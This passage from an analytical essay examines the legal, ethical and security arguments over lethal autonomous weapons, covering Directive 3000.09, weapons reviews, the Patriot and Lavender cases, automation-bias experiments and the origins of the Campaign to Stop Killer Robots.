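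Anderson (2017) asked why governments were in a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons that were then "merely hypothetical" but showed little interest in a treaty on cyber weapons, which already existed and were spreading. Autonomous weapons are no longer so hypothetical, which weakens that part of his argument.

### What a ban would catch

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American lawmakers, notes that international discussions have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A treaty banning every weapon that can select and attack a target would cover a warship's last defence against missiles, while a narrower ban might cover no weapon that anyone owns. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which makes a ban that is too broad or too narrow more likely.

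This objection is strong against a blanket ban but fairly weak against the ICRC's proposal, which would allow weapons that attack objects of a military nature, under limits. It still has some force in borderline cases. An automatic gun that guards a base against drones could also fire at people climbing the fence, and treaty negotiators would have to decide whether to ban owning that gun or only using it against people.

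Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to adopt a much broader definition of autonomous weapons, one that includes software that picks targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to strike increasingly happens there. They propose this to improve testing and accountability, not to ban anything. If treaty negotiators used the same definition for a prohibition, it would cover much of modern military software.

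### Whether existing law is enough

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replied to Human Rights Watch in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). His argument relies on the difference between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a lawful one. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody could ever direct it at a military target. Otherwise, whether it is lawful depends on how it is used. A weapon that attacks any large ship might be lawful to use in a stretch of ocean where only warships sail, but plainly unlawful to use outside a commercial port.

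Schmitt thinks that armies could program cautious limits on civilian harm into autonomous weapons in advance, and that the commander who chose to use such a weapon would remain responsible. He also argues that the duty of precautions might even legally oblige a commander who had an autonomous weapon to use it, if it would spare more civilians than the alternatives without sacrificing any military advantage.

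Anderson and Waxman (2013), in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reach a similar conclusion on more practical grounds. They doubt that a treaty could set a limit that would hold, because autonomy arrives in small steps, each of which may look like a sensible improvement to an existing weapon. They would instead let codes of conduct develop gradually from existing law.

Schmitt argues persuasively that some uses of these weapons would be lawful, but that doesn't show that existing law is good enough. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 because they wanted a clearer rule, without first agreeing that existing law already forbade them. Lawyers also still disagree about what counts as one attack, so two armies could behave very differently and both claim to obey the law.

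Defenders of existing law rely heavily on weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group Article 36 took its name from this rule.) The treaty prescribes no procedure, but a typical review goes like this:

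1. Officials describe the weapon, its intended targets and the setting in which the army expects to use it, and collect test results.
2. Lawyers check whether a treaty already bans that type of weapon.
3. They ask whether its normal use would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects.
4. They approve it, reject it or attach conditions, such as use only at sea. A substantial change to the weapon calls for another review.

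Reviewing a rifle is relatively simple because the lawyer can leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice, so the lawyer needs to know how the software behaves where the army will use it and whether the last update changed its behavior. The state that wants the weapon also carries out the review and needn't publish it, and only a minority of the treaty's parties are known to have a regular review procedure.

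The United States, Israel and India never joined the protocol. American forces review weapons under their own policy, which a defence secretary can change. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up purchases of anti-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of getting the required information. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Ten days may be plenty of time to review a gun that fires nets, but it would be very little for software that has to tell an enemy drone from a civilian helicopter.

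### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop". The last known public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't require a human in the loop. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer might meet that standard by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, without seeing what the weapon hits.

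Most of the directive is about testing and permission. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool the weapons. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, and each approval requires a legal review.

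Several kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they target only objects.
- Supervised weapons that target objects in order to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers.

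The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is broad because it isn't limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. The armed boats in the invented strait could arguably have qualified if an operator had been supervising them, even though their return fire started a battle. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense reported that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system, including weapons that target people.

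The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed January 2023 as its latest update. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue a new version and required yearly reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive so quickly. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and no new text seems to have become public by early December.

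Other plans have moved faster. In April, the military approved a revised targeting manual that warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants "autonomous fires", or automated attacks with weapons such as artillery, by fiscal year 2028.

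Outsiders have little way to judge how well the directive works. The Pentagon would not tell reporters how it was carrying out the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's plan for responsible AI, and an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found 29 of that plan's 64 tasks unfinished. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the office responsible had filled three of its ten posts. The auditors also questioned officials on ten AI projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone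 would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The case for relying on existing rules is weaker if those who apply them are so short of staff.

Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should put human responsibility for the use of force into law. A Senate committee had already taken a first step towards this on 10 June, when it approved a bill that emphasises human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

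### Why four governments object

The United States, Russia, Israel and India all accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and all have resisted a new treaty, though for partly different reasons.

American officials have relied on the humanitarian argument. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, they described how autonomy could spare civilians, for instance through munitions that disarm themselves and software that shows commanders where civilians are. Trump's 2026 memorandum also promises precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, but it emphasises speed and staying ahead of competitors much more.

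Russia also claimed in a 2019 paper for the same talks that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. It accepts human control in principle, but its distinctive concern is that each state should decide for itself what form that control takes. It has also proposed a definition that covers only fully autonomous uncrewed systems "other than ordnance", which would exclude loitering munitions.

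Israeli delegates have objected to the idea that machines "decide" whom to kill. They argue that a commander makes that decision when deploying a weapon whose behaviour and surroundings he or she understands, and that autonomy can make the strike more precise. This is close to the ICRC's account of who carries out an attack, though the ICRC, unlike Israel, concludes that new rules are needed. Israel also has a practical interest in autonomy, since it depends on missile defence and makes the Harpy.

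India has called a binding treaty premature and wants discussion to stay in the CCW, where every member has a veto. It worries more about never catching up than about losing a lead, and has warned against rules that would widen the technology gap between states. In 2014 its ambassador also warned that governments might be encouraged to use force if they expected fewer casualties, which is one of the security scholars' main arguments for restricting these weapons.

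## Whether greater accuracy or human supervision would meet the objections

Governments that resist a treaty usually assure their critics that autonomous weapons will make fewer mistakes than soldiers and that a person will stay in charge of them. The disagreements among rights advocates, security scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers become clear if we assume that each promise is fully kept, because a remedy that satisfies one group can make another more worried.

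### A weapon that never mistakes a civilian

If engineers built a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter, much of the legal objection would disappear. No young man would die because he resembled the fighters in the training data, and there would be far fewer wrongful deaths for which nobody could be held responsible.

Some of the legal objection would remain even if a weapon could reliably tell fighters from civilians. It would also have to recognise when a fighter was wounded or surrendering. If it correctly identified a fighter in a crowded café, someone would still have to judge whether killing him was worth the likely deaths of the people around him. If the weapon could recognise surrender and count bystanders perfectly, the main legal dispute would be about how many civilian deaths a commander had set it to allow.

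The argument from dignity, which never depended on errors, would be untouched.

Perfect identification of civilians would also do little to prevent escalation, because two navies can correctly identify each other's warships and still start a war that neither government wanted. Better object recognition would prevent some accidents. In the invented strait, South's boat would not have misclassified North's decoys as missiles. But accuracy makes a surprise attack more tempting, as in the example of the 20 mobile missile launchers. And a government could more easily win public support for a war if it could promise that no civilians would die.

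Catastrophic-risk researchers consider a perfectly accurate weapon worse than an inaccurate one, because software that can identify every civilian in order to spare them could also be used to target them. An attacker would only need to reverse the rule about whom to strike.

Suppose a ruler wants to kill 1,000 opposition organisers in a city of a million people, using drones that recognise faces. If the software finds every organiser but wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000, it will also flag about 1,000 strangers, so half of the dead will be people the ruler did not want to kill, including some of the ruler's own supporters. With perfect software, the ruler would need half as many drones and could credibly tell everyone else that they were safe as long as they stayed quiet.

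Defenders of these weapons might propose one that never attacks a civilian, whoever gives the order. That would be a much better safeguard against massacres, but it would take more than greater accuracy, because the owner would have to be unable to change the weapon's rules. Few armies would buy a weapon they couldn't reprogramme. The safeguard also might not prevent a coup, since the troops guarding a parliament are not civilians.

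### What the approving person is for

All three groups prefer human approval of every strike to perfect accuracy, but they want that approval for different reasons.

Rights advocates want human supervision to provide a moral agent, someone who considers the victim's life and can answer for taking it. Security scholars mostly want it to delay escalation, and Horowitz lists the "sidestepping of human firebreaks to escalation" among the dangers that people see in military AI. Catastrophic-risk researchers want many people who might refuse to take part, because a massacre or a coup is hard to organise if it needs thousands of willing helpers.

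An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can hardly be weighing the victim's life. But a 20-second delay might have prevented the battle in the strait, which began within four seconds. A timer could impose the same delay with no person involved. Making both sides' boats wait 30 seconds before firing would partly meet the security scholars' objections but do almost nothing to meet those of rights advocates.

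How well approval protects against mass killing depends on how long each approval takes. For the invented attack with 100,000 small drones, the numbers would be:

| Time per approval | Approvals in an eight-hour shift | Officers needed to approve all 100,000 in one shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 70 |
| 3 minutes | 160 | 625 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 2,084 |

A rule that someone must approve each strike would stop a lone attacker. But if approvals were hurried, the attacker would need only 70 accomplices, compared with the 5,000 soldiers in the earlier example of a massacre with rifles, and fewer still if the strikes were spread over several days.

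The competing standards for human control serve these purposes unequally. "Meaningful human control" requires understanding and responsibility, which suits those who want a moral agent involved. An officer can exercise the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" entirely before launch. Someone is then answerable, but after launch there is no delay and no chance for anyone to refuse. Army researchers use a third phrase, "effective human supervisory control", to mean that soldiers make the final decision to fire and don't simply accept what the software recommends. As usually stated, none of these standards specifies how many people must take part, which is what matters most for preventing a coup.

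Software can reduce the number of people in a position to object, even if it leaves every decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, an American program that helps officers identify targets. With it, 20 people in one Army corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if all 20 were conscientious, only a hundredth as many people could object.

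### The Patriot crews

All of these hopes depend on the person really making the decision. The best-documented case in which people failed to do so involves the American crews who supervised Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked for a study of how this had happened, complaining of "a lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation" among operators. Hawley (2007) reports the findings in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting machines to the people who use them). Tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills that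 rarely required judgement. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its air-defence culture taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question.

Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, who did largely what the Army had trained them to do. Over 25 years, engineers had gradually added automation until the crew's job changed from operating a machine to supervising one, but nobody had worked out what a supervisor needed to know.

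A separate inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that the Patriot's operation was "largely automatic". That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The electronic system for telling friend from foe also performed very poorly, and weak communications could cut a battery off from other sources of information. Even an alert operator might therefore have lacked good grounds for overruling the software.

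Critics and defenders can both cite figures from this record. American Patriot units fired at 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. That percentage is the better guide to whether an operator should trust a recommendation to fire. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 flights, which is the better guide to a pilot's risk.

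Both inquiries recommended giving operators more control, but it is hard to estimate how much protection would be lost by doing so. The largely automatic system also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage, whereas a crew that checked every recommendation at length might have let one through.

People also make such mistakes with less help from software. In a third incident in the same war, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter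 jet over the Red Sea that had been mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both pilots ejected safely.

### Experiments on trusting a machine

The Patriot crews seem to have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Experiments can measure how often people make each error, but not in combat.

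Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest military experiment of this kind, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which a journal published in 2024. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from features such as tail shape whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI program or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right in some rounds and wrong in others.

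Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations they received. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. They think that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it, while those who know a lot are better at judging when to follow its advice.

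This measure includes sensible changes of mind as well as foolish ones, because some of the advice was correct. The average participant also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, and so had good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment is therefore good evidence about who defers to AI, but weaker evidence that they defer too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves:

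| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, estimated share of trials in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were misled by bad advice less than half as often as the public. They switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference between cadets and the public but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, but the difference persisted after a statistical adjustment for this, which makes skill a less likely explanation.

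These results are encouraging for young officers, but the test was easier than real supervision in several ways. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably helped them resist it, whereas many targeting officers see the software's suggestion first. Participants could also find the answer by looking at a wing, made only ten judgements, and had no commander demanding more targets. The cadets' reluctance to accept good advice is also a problem, since a supervisor who rejects correct warnings can get people killed.

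People supervising different military systems probably need to guard against different biases. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that confirmation bias and the way software presents a choice matter a great deal in decision support, but may have no effect once a person has left a missile-defence system to run by itself. Automation bias could still have influenced the earlier decision to trust that system. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also feared automation bias in nuclear command.

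Greater accuracy can also weaken human supervision. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, an officer who reviews 100 suggestions a day will see about ten mistakes a day. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the officer will see about one every ten days and may well have stopped checking for mistakes by then.

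The more accurate system could still be safer overall. If officers caught half the mistakes of a system that was wrong 10% of the time, 5% of its suggestions would be uncaught errors. If they caught only a tenth of the mistakes of a system that was wrong 0.1% of the time, the figure would be 0.09%. People who mainly want fewer wrongful deaths should therefore prefer the second system, but it should trouble those who want a person to make the decision, because the officers would contribute almost nothing.

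### Lavender

The most disputed example of people approving a machine's suggestions comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli targeting program in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*. According to his unnamed sources, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war and was wrong in about 10% of cases. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

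The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources' claims, quoted the IDF's description of Lavender as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". In a statement published as *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, the IDF said it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

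If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. Checking a target's sex could catch few of the mistakes, since a civilian man would pass. Even a review that caught nine mistakes in ten would leave 370 people wrongly flagged.

The 3,700 is not a death toll, because the army did not necessarily bomb everyone on the list. The figure also leaves out bystanders. In December 2024, The Washington Post cited Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, as saying that the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. A perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed that policy. The army says its assessments of civilian harm comply with the law.

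The Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems, and its findings support parts of both accounts. Three of them said that Lavender scored each person on how likely he was to be a militant, and that things like sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones raised the score. That is hard to reconcile with calling it merely a database. But vetting a suggested target took from three minutes to five hours, far longer than 20 seconds, and an intelligence official said that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation.

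The Post's sources also described how the army weakened these checks. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction, and another source said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

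Vetting 37,000 people would take 1,850 hours at three minutes each, or 185,000 hours at five hours each. The targeting centre had about 300 soldiers. If each had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, they could have finished the quicker review in under a day and the slower one in 77 days. The slower review would take too long for a commander who wants thousands of targets in the first weeks of a war.

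Kahn and colleagues cite the same investigation and conclude that early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. The Post's evidence supports the point about commanders better than the point about timing, since some targets apparently received hardly any check. Experts in law and AI warfare similarly told +972 Magazine that human decisions caused the destruction in Gaza, not machines that had escaped control.

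If that is right, automation bias is only part of the problem. Some soldiers did trust the software itself. One told +972, as quoted in the London Review of Books, that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and that the machine "did it coldly". But an officer who approves targets quickly under orders isn't necessarily biased, and better training wouldn't help much. Commanders decided how much checking to require, and the formal rule that a person must approve each strike did not stop them from requiring less.

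Other programs added to the pressure on reviewers. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel, a program that identifies buildings and other sites, produced 100 a day. That is 730 times as many, and no army could increase its number of reviewers that much. The Post also found that senior commanders did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person, so they couldn't know which ones to treat with more suspicion.

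The army also used software to estimate how many civilians were near a target, partly from mobile phones connecting to nearby masts. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a related tool that used phone locations to monitor whether people had left northern Gaza. Such an estimate might leave out a family whose phones had no power, and the officer approving the strike would see only a reassuringly low number.

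Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on machines rather than from autonomy itself. Gaza and the Patriot incidents fit that view well, but the strait fits it much less well, because the danger there came from two machines reacting to each other before anybody could rely on either.

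### Remedies and evidence

Two other remedies are also partial. A crisis hotline lets governments talk before a clash spreads, but it would have been too slow to prevent the first shots in the strait. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would meet most of the humanitarian objections but would still allow armed boats and anti-radar weapons.

| Remedy | Unlawful killing | Loss of dignity | Escalation | Mass killing and seized power |
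|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect accuracy | Helps greatly, but someone must still judge proportionality | No help | Prevents some accidents, makes surprise attacks more tempting | Makes both worse |
| A person approves each strike | Helps if that person has time and information | Helps if that person truly considers the victim | Helps by adding delay | Helps if approval takes many people who can refuse |
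| Crisis hotlines | Little help | No help | Help after the first clash | Little help |
| Ban on anti-personnel systems | Helps greatly | Helps, though crews of vehicles could still die | Little help | Helps if governments obey it, including at home |

Rights advocates who rely on the legal argument should soften their opposition if independent trials show that a weapon recognises surrender and injury at least as well as soldiers do, even when an enemy tries to fool it. No trial could persuade those who rely on dignity, but they might still accept decision support if armies could show that officers really make the decisions. Armies could test this in an exercise by slipping known mistakes into the list of suggested targets and counting how many the officers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If the officers caught very few,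 armies would have to stop citing their approval as a safeguard.

Security scholars would get useful evidence from running the same wargame several times with crewed forces and several times with autonomous ones, a comparison that RAND's single game could not provide. Records of real encounters between uncrewed patrols would be even more useful. Several tense years without an unintended shot would weaken the fear of a flash war, while one exchange of fire that neither government had ordered would strongly support it.

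Catastrophic-risk researchers disagree most about whether cheap defences can stop a large swarm, and armies could test that on a range with a few thousand drones and no people. The fear of a coup depends more on how many people it takes to operate, supply and repair each armed machine. If that number stayed high, a ruler would still need the cooperation of thousands who could refuse. A steep fall would be a reason to worry even if every weapon was accurate and an officer approved every strike.

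## How the groups came to campaign together

Rights advocates, security scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers have often signed the same petitions against autonomous weapons, though each group would need different evidence to change its mind. Their alliance grew out of a meeting of four academics in 2009, five years before the Future of Life Institute was founded.

### From four academics to a coalition

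That September, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow met in Sheffield, with one of them joining electronically. They had read one another's papers and, as Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recalled in *Armed military robots* (2013), discovered that they shared concerns about plans for armed uncrewed vehicles. Some of their concerns differed, but all four felt that something needed to be done, and they founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

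In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders asked governments only to start discussing arms control for military robots. They put the threat to peace and international security ahead of the danger to civilians. Their proposed agenda included a ban on armed autonomous vehicles, limits on the range and weapons of remotely piloted ones, and bans on nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles and robot weapons in space. They gave half a sentence to the moral argument that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people.

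In 2010 ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin, funded by a German peace-research foundation and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust in Britain. Participants adopted a longer statement by majority vote, and 21 of them signed it. ICRAC acknowledged that others disagreed with details of the text and with its ethics and political strategy, and that some could not sign because of where they worked.

The Berlin signatories gave most of the reasons people now give against autonomous weapons. They warned of indiscriminate force, unclear responsibility for war crimes, faster wars and regional instability. In a footnote, they described the "nightmare" of people losing control over security and war to an armed, autonomous technology. The fear of losing control was therefore part of the campaign well before catastrophic-risk researchers joined it in large numbers. The same footnote allowed exceptions where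 automation was long established or clearly needed to protect people from an immediate threat.

Although Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had both signed in Berlin, they later argued that a blanket ban would face problems in defining autonomy and verifying what a weapon could do. They suggested that the American president begin with an order limiting when US weapons could start lethal action by themselves.

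ICRAC had arguments but little experience of getting treaties passed. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, approached the committee early on. Human Rights Watch followed in February 2012 to discuss how ICRAC's concerns related to humanitarian law. That October the three groups met in New York with a Dutch peace group, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that grew out of concern about nuclear weapons. They decided to form a coalition and launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 23 April 2013.

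The coalition wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which was much narrower than ICRAC's original agenda. The proposal no longer included limits on piloted drones, presumably because several governments already relied on them and would have fought any treaty that restricted them. Altmann kept arguing for those limits. ICRAC's own demand became narrower and firmer. In May 2014, Sharkey announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014) that the committee had started an international discussion. Two months later, Sauer published *ICRAC's new mission statement* (2014), which called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons "in all circumstances".

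### What people signed

The alliance's main texts differ a good deal in who signed them and why:

| Text | Signatories | Request | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC mission, 2009 | Four academics | Talks on arms control for military robots | Peace and security, danger to civilians |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013 | A coalition of civil-society groups | A treaty banning fully autonomous weapons | Morality, humanitarian law, accountability |
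| Researchers' open letter, 2015 | 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 others by January 2016 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | An arms race, cheap weapons, a backlash against AI |
| Company founders' open letter, 2017 | 116 founders of robotics and AI companies | Protection from these weapons through the CCW | Faster and larger wars, terror, hacking |
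| Pledge, 2018 | More than 200 organisations and 3,000 individuals | New laws, and a personal refusal to help build the weapons | Nobody culpable, instability, oppression |
| Joint appeal, 2023 | The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross | A treaty by 2026 with bans and restrictions | A moral line, unpredictable effects, easier wars |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations at its launch | An international agreement on limits for AI by the end of 2026 | Pandemics, manipulation, loss of control, abuses of human rights |

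The 2015 letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that the Future of Life Institute had "helped organize" it. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that it was meant to help advance the UN talks.

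The signatories mentioned the familiar dispute over whether robots would spare soldiers or make wars easier to start, but said the key question was whether to begin a global AI arms race. They argued that if one major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, others would almost inevitably follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they said, they would become cheap enough to mass-produce and would be "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, and terrorists, dictators and warlords could use them for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group.

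This is a security argument, and its conclusion is close to Aguirre's later argument about mass killing. The words "dignity" and "accountability" do not appear in the letter, and the signatories mentioned legality only when they said that armies could field the weapons within years, "practically if not legally". They also had a professional motive, since they did not want weapons to tarnish their field and turn the public against AI.

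Human-rights campaigners had asked for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, while the researchers' open letter called for a ban only on offensive ones. This was a real concession to armed forces. *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* (2015), in The Conversation, said militaries could still use any defensive technology they liked. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the campaigners' coalition, still welcomed the letter. Its *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) begins by describing a call to ban weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and the word "offensive" appears only near the end, in a quotation.

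In August 2017, 116 company founders, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, signed a second letter. They asked the CCW's members to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", which a government could claim to do with a code of conduct, but news outlets widely reported the letter as a demand for a ban.

The Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge is closer to the rights advocates' case than the 2015 letter was. Its signatories agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine", and objected that others, or nobody, would be culpable for the deaths, a point missing from the 2015 letter. Their concern about an arms race came second, in what they called a pragmatic argument that the weapons would destabilise every country.

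Humanitarian officials in turn borrowed arguments about security risks. In their joint appeal of October 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross, called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". They also warned that these weapons could make conflicts easier to start and escalate violence by accident, and cited warnings from scientists and industry leaders responsible for the technology.

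By 2025 autonomous weapons had become one concern among many. The Global Call for AI Red Lines brought together AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio with Mary Robinson, a former UN human-rights commissioner. Russell's research centre at Berkeley helped organise it. The short text that people signed does not mention autonomous weapons, but the organisers gave them, along with AI control of nuclear weapons, as examples of what governments might prohibit. Someone could therefore sign out of concern about engineered pandemics without having a firm opinion on autonomous weapons.

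### One phrase, several meanings

Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It spread quickly, partly because people could support it without agreeing on what it required.

The groups' positions would apply differently to a Harpy that a commander sends to circle over a stretch of sea for three hours and destroy any enemy radar it detects. ICRAC's 2014 mission would prohibit the weapon. Under the 2015 letter, its legality would depend on whether this use is offensive and whether choosing the area and the hours counts as meaningful control. Guterres and Spoljaric drew their moral line at machines that target people, so a treaty based on their appeal might restrict the Harpy but not ban it. An engineer who had taken the 2018 pledge would have to decide whether a weapon that targets a radar, but may kill the radar's crew, is a lethal autonomous weapon.

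The phrase also left open what to do about software that suggests targets, since people disagree about when an officer's approval counts as meaningful.

The Global Call uses "meaningful human control" in yet another sense, warning that such control will become increasingly difficult to exert over advanced AI in general. A lawyer who wants an officer to consider each target and a researcher who fears a superintelligence can now both call for meaningful human control, though a rule that satisfied one of them might do nothing for the other.

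### What each partner brought

The organisations that had campaigned against landmines knew how to work with sympathetic governments and keep a coalition together. Jody Williams, who won a Nobel Peace Prize for that work, appeared beside Sharkey at the 2013 launch. The organisations' strongest evidence against mines had come from interviewing survivors and documenting injuries in the field. They had no comparable evidence on fully autonomous weapons in 2013, so they had to argue mostly about the future.

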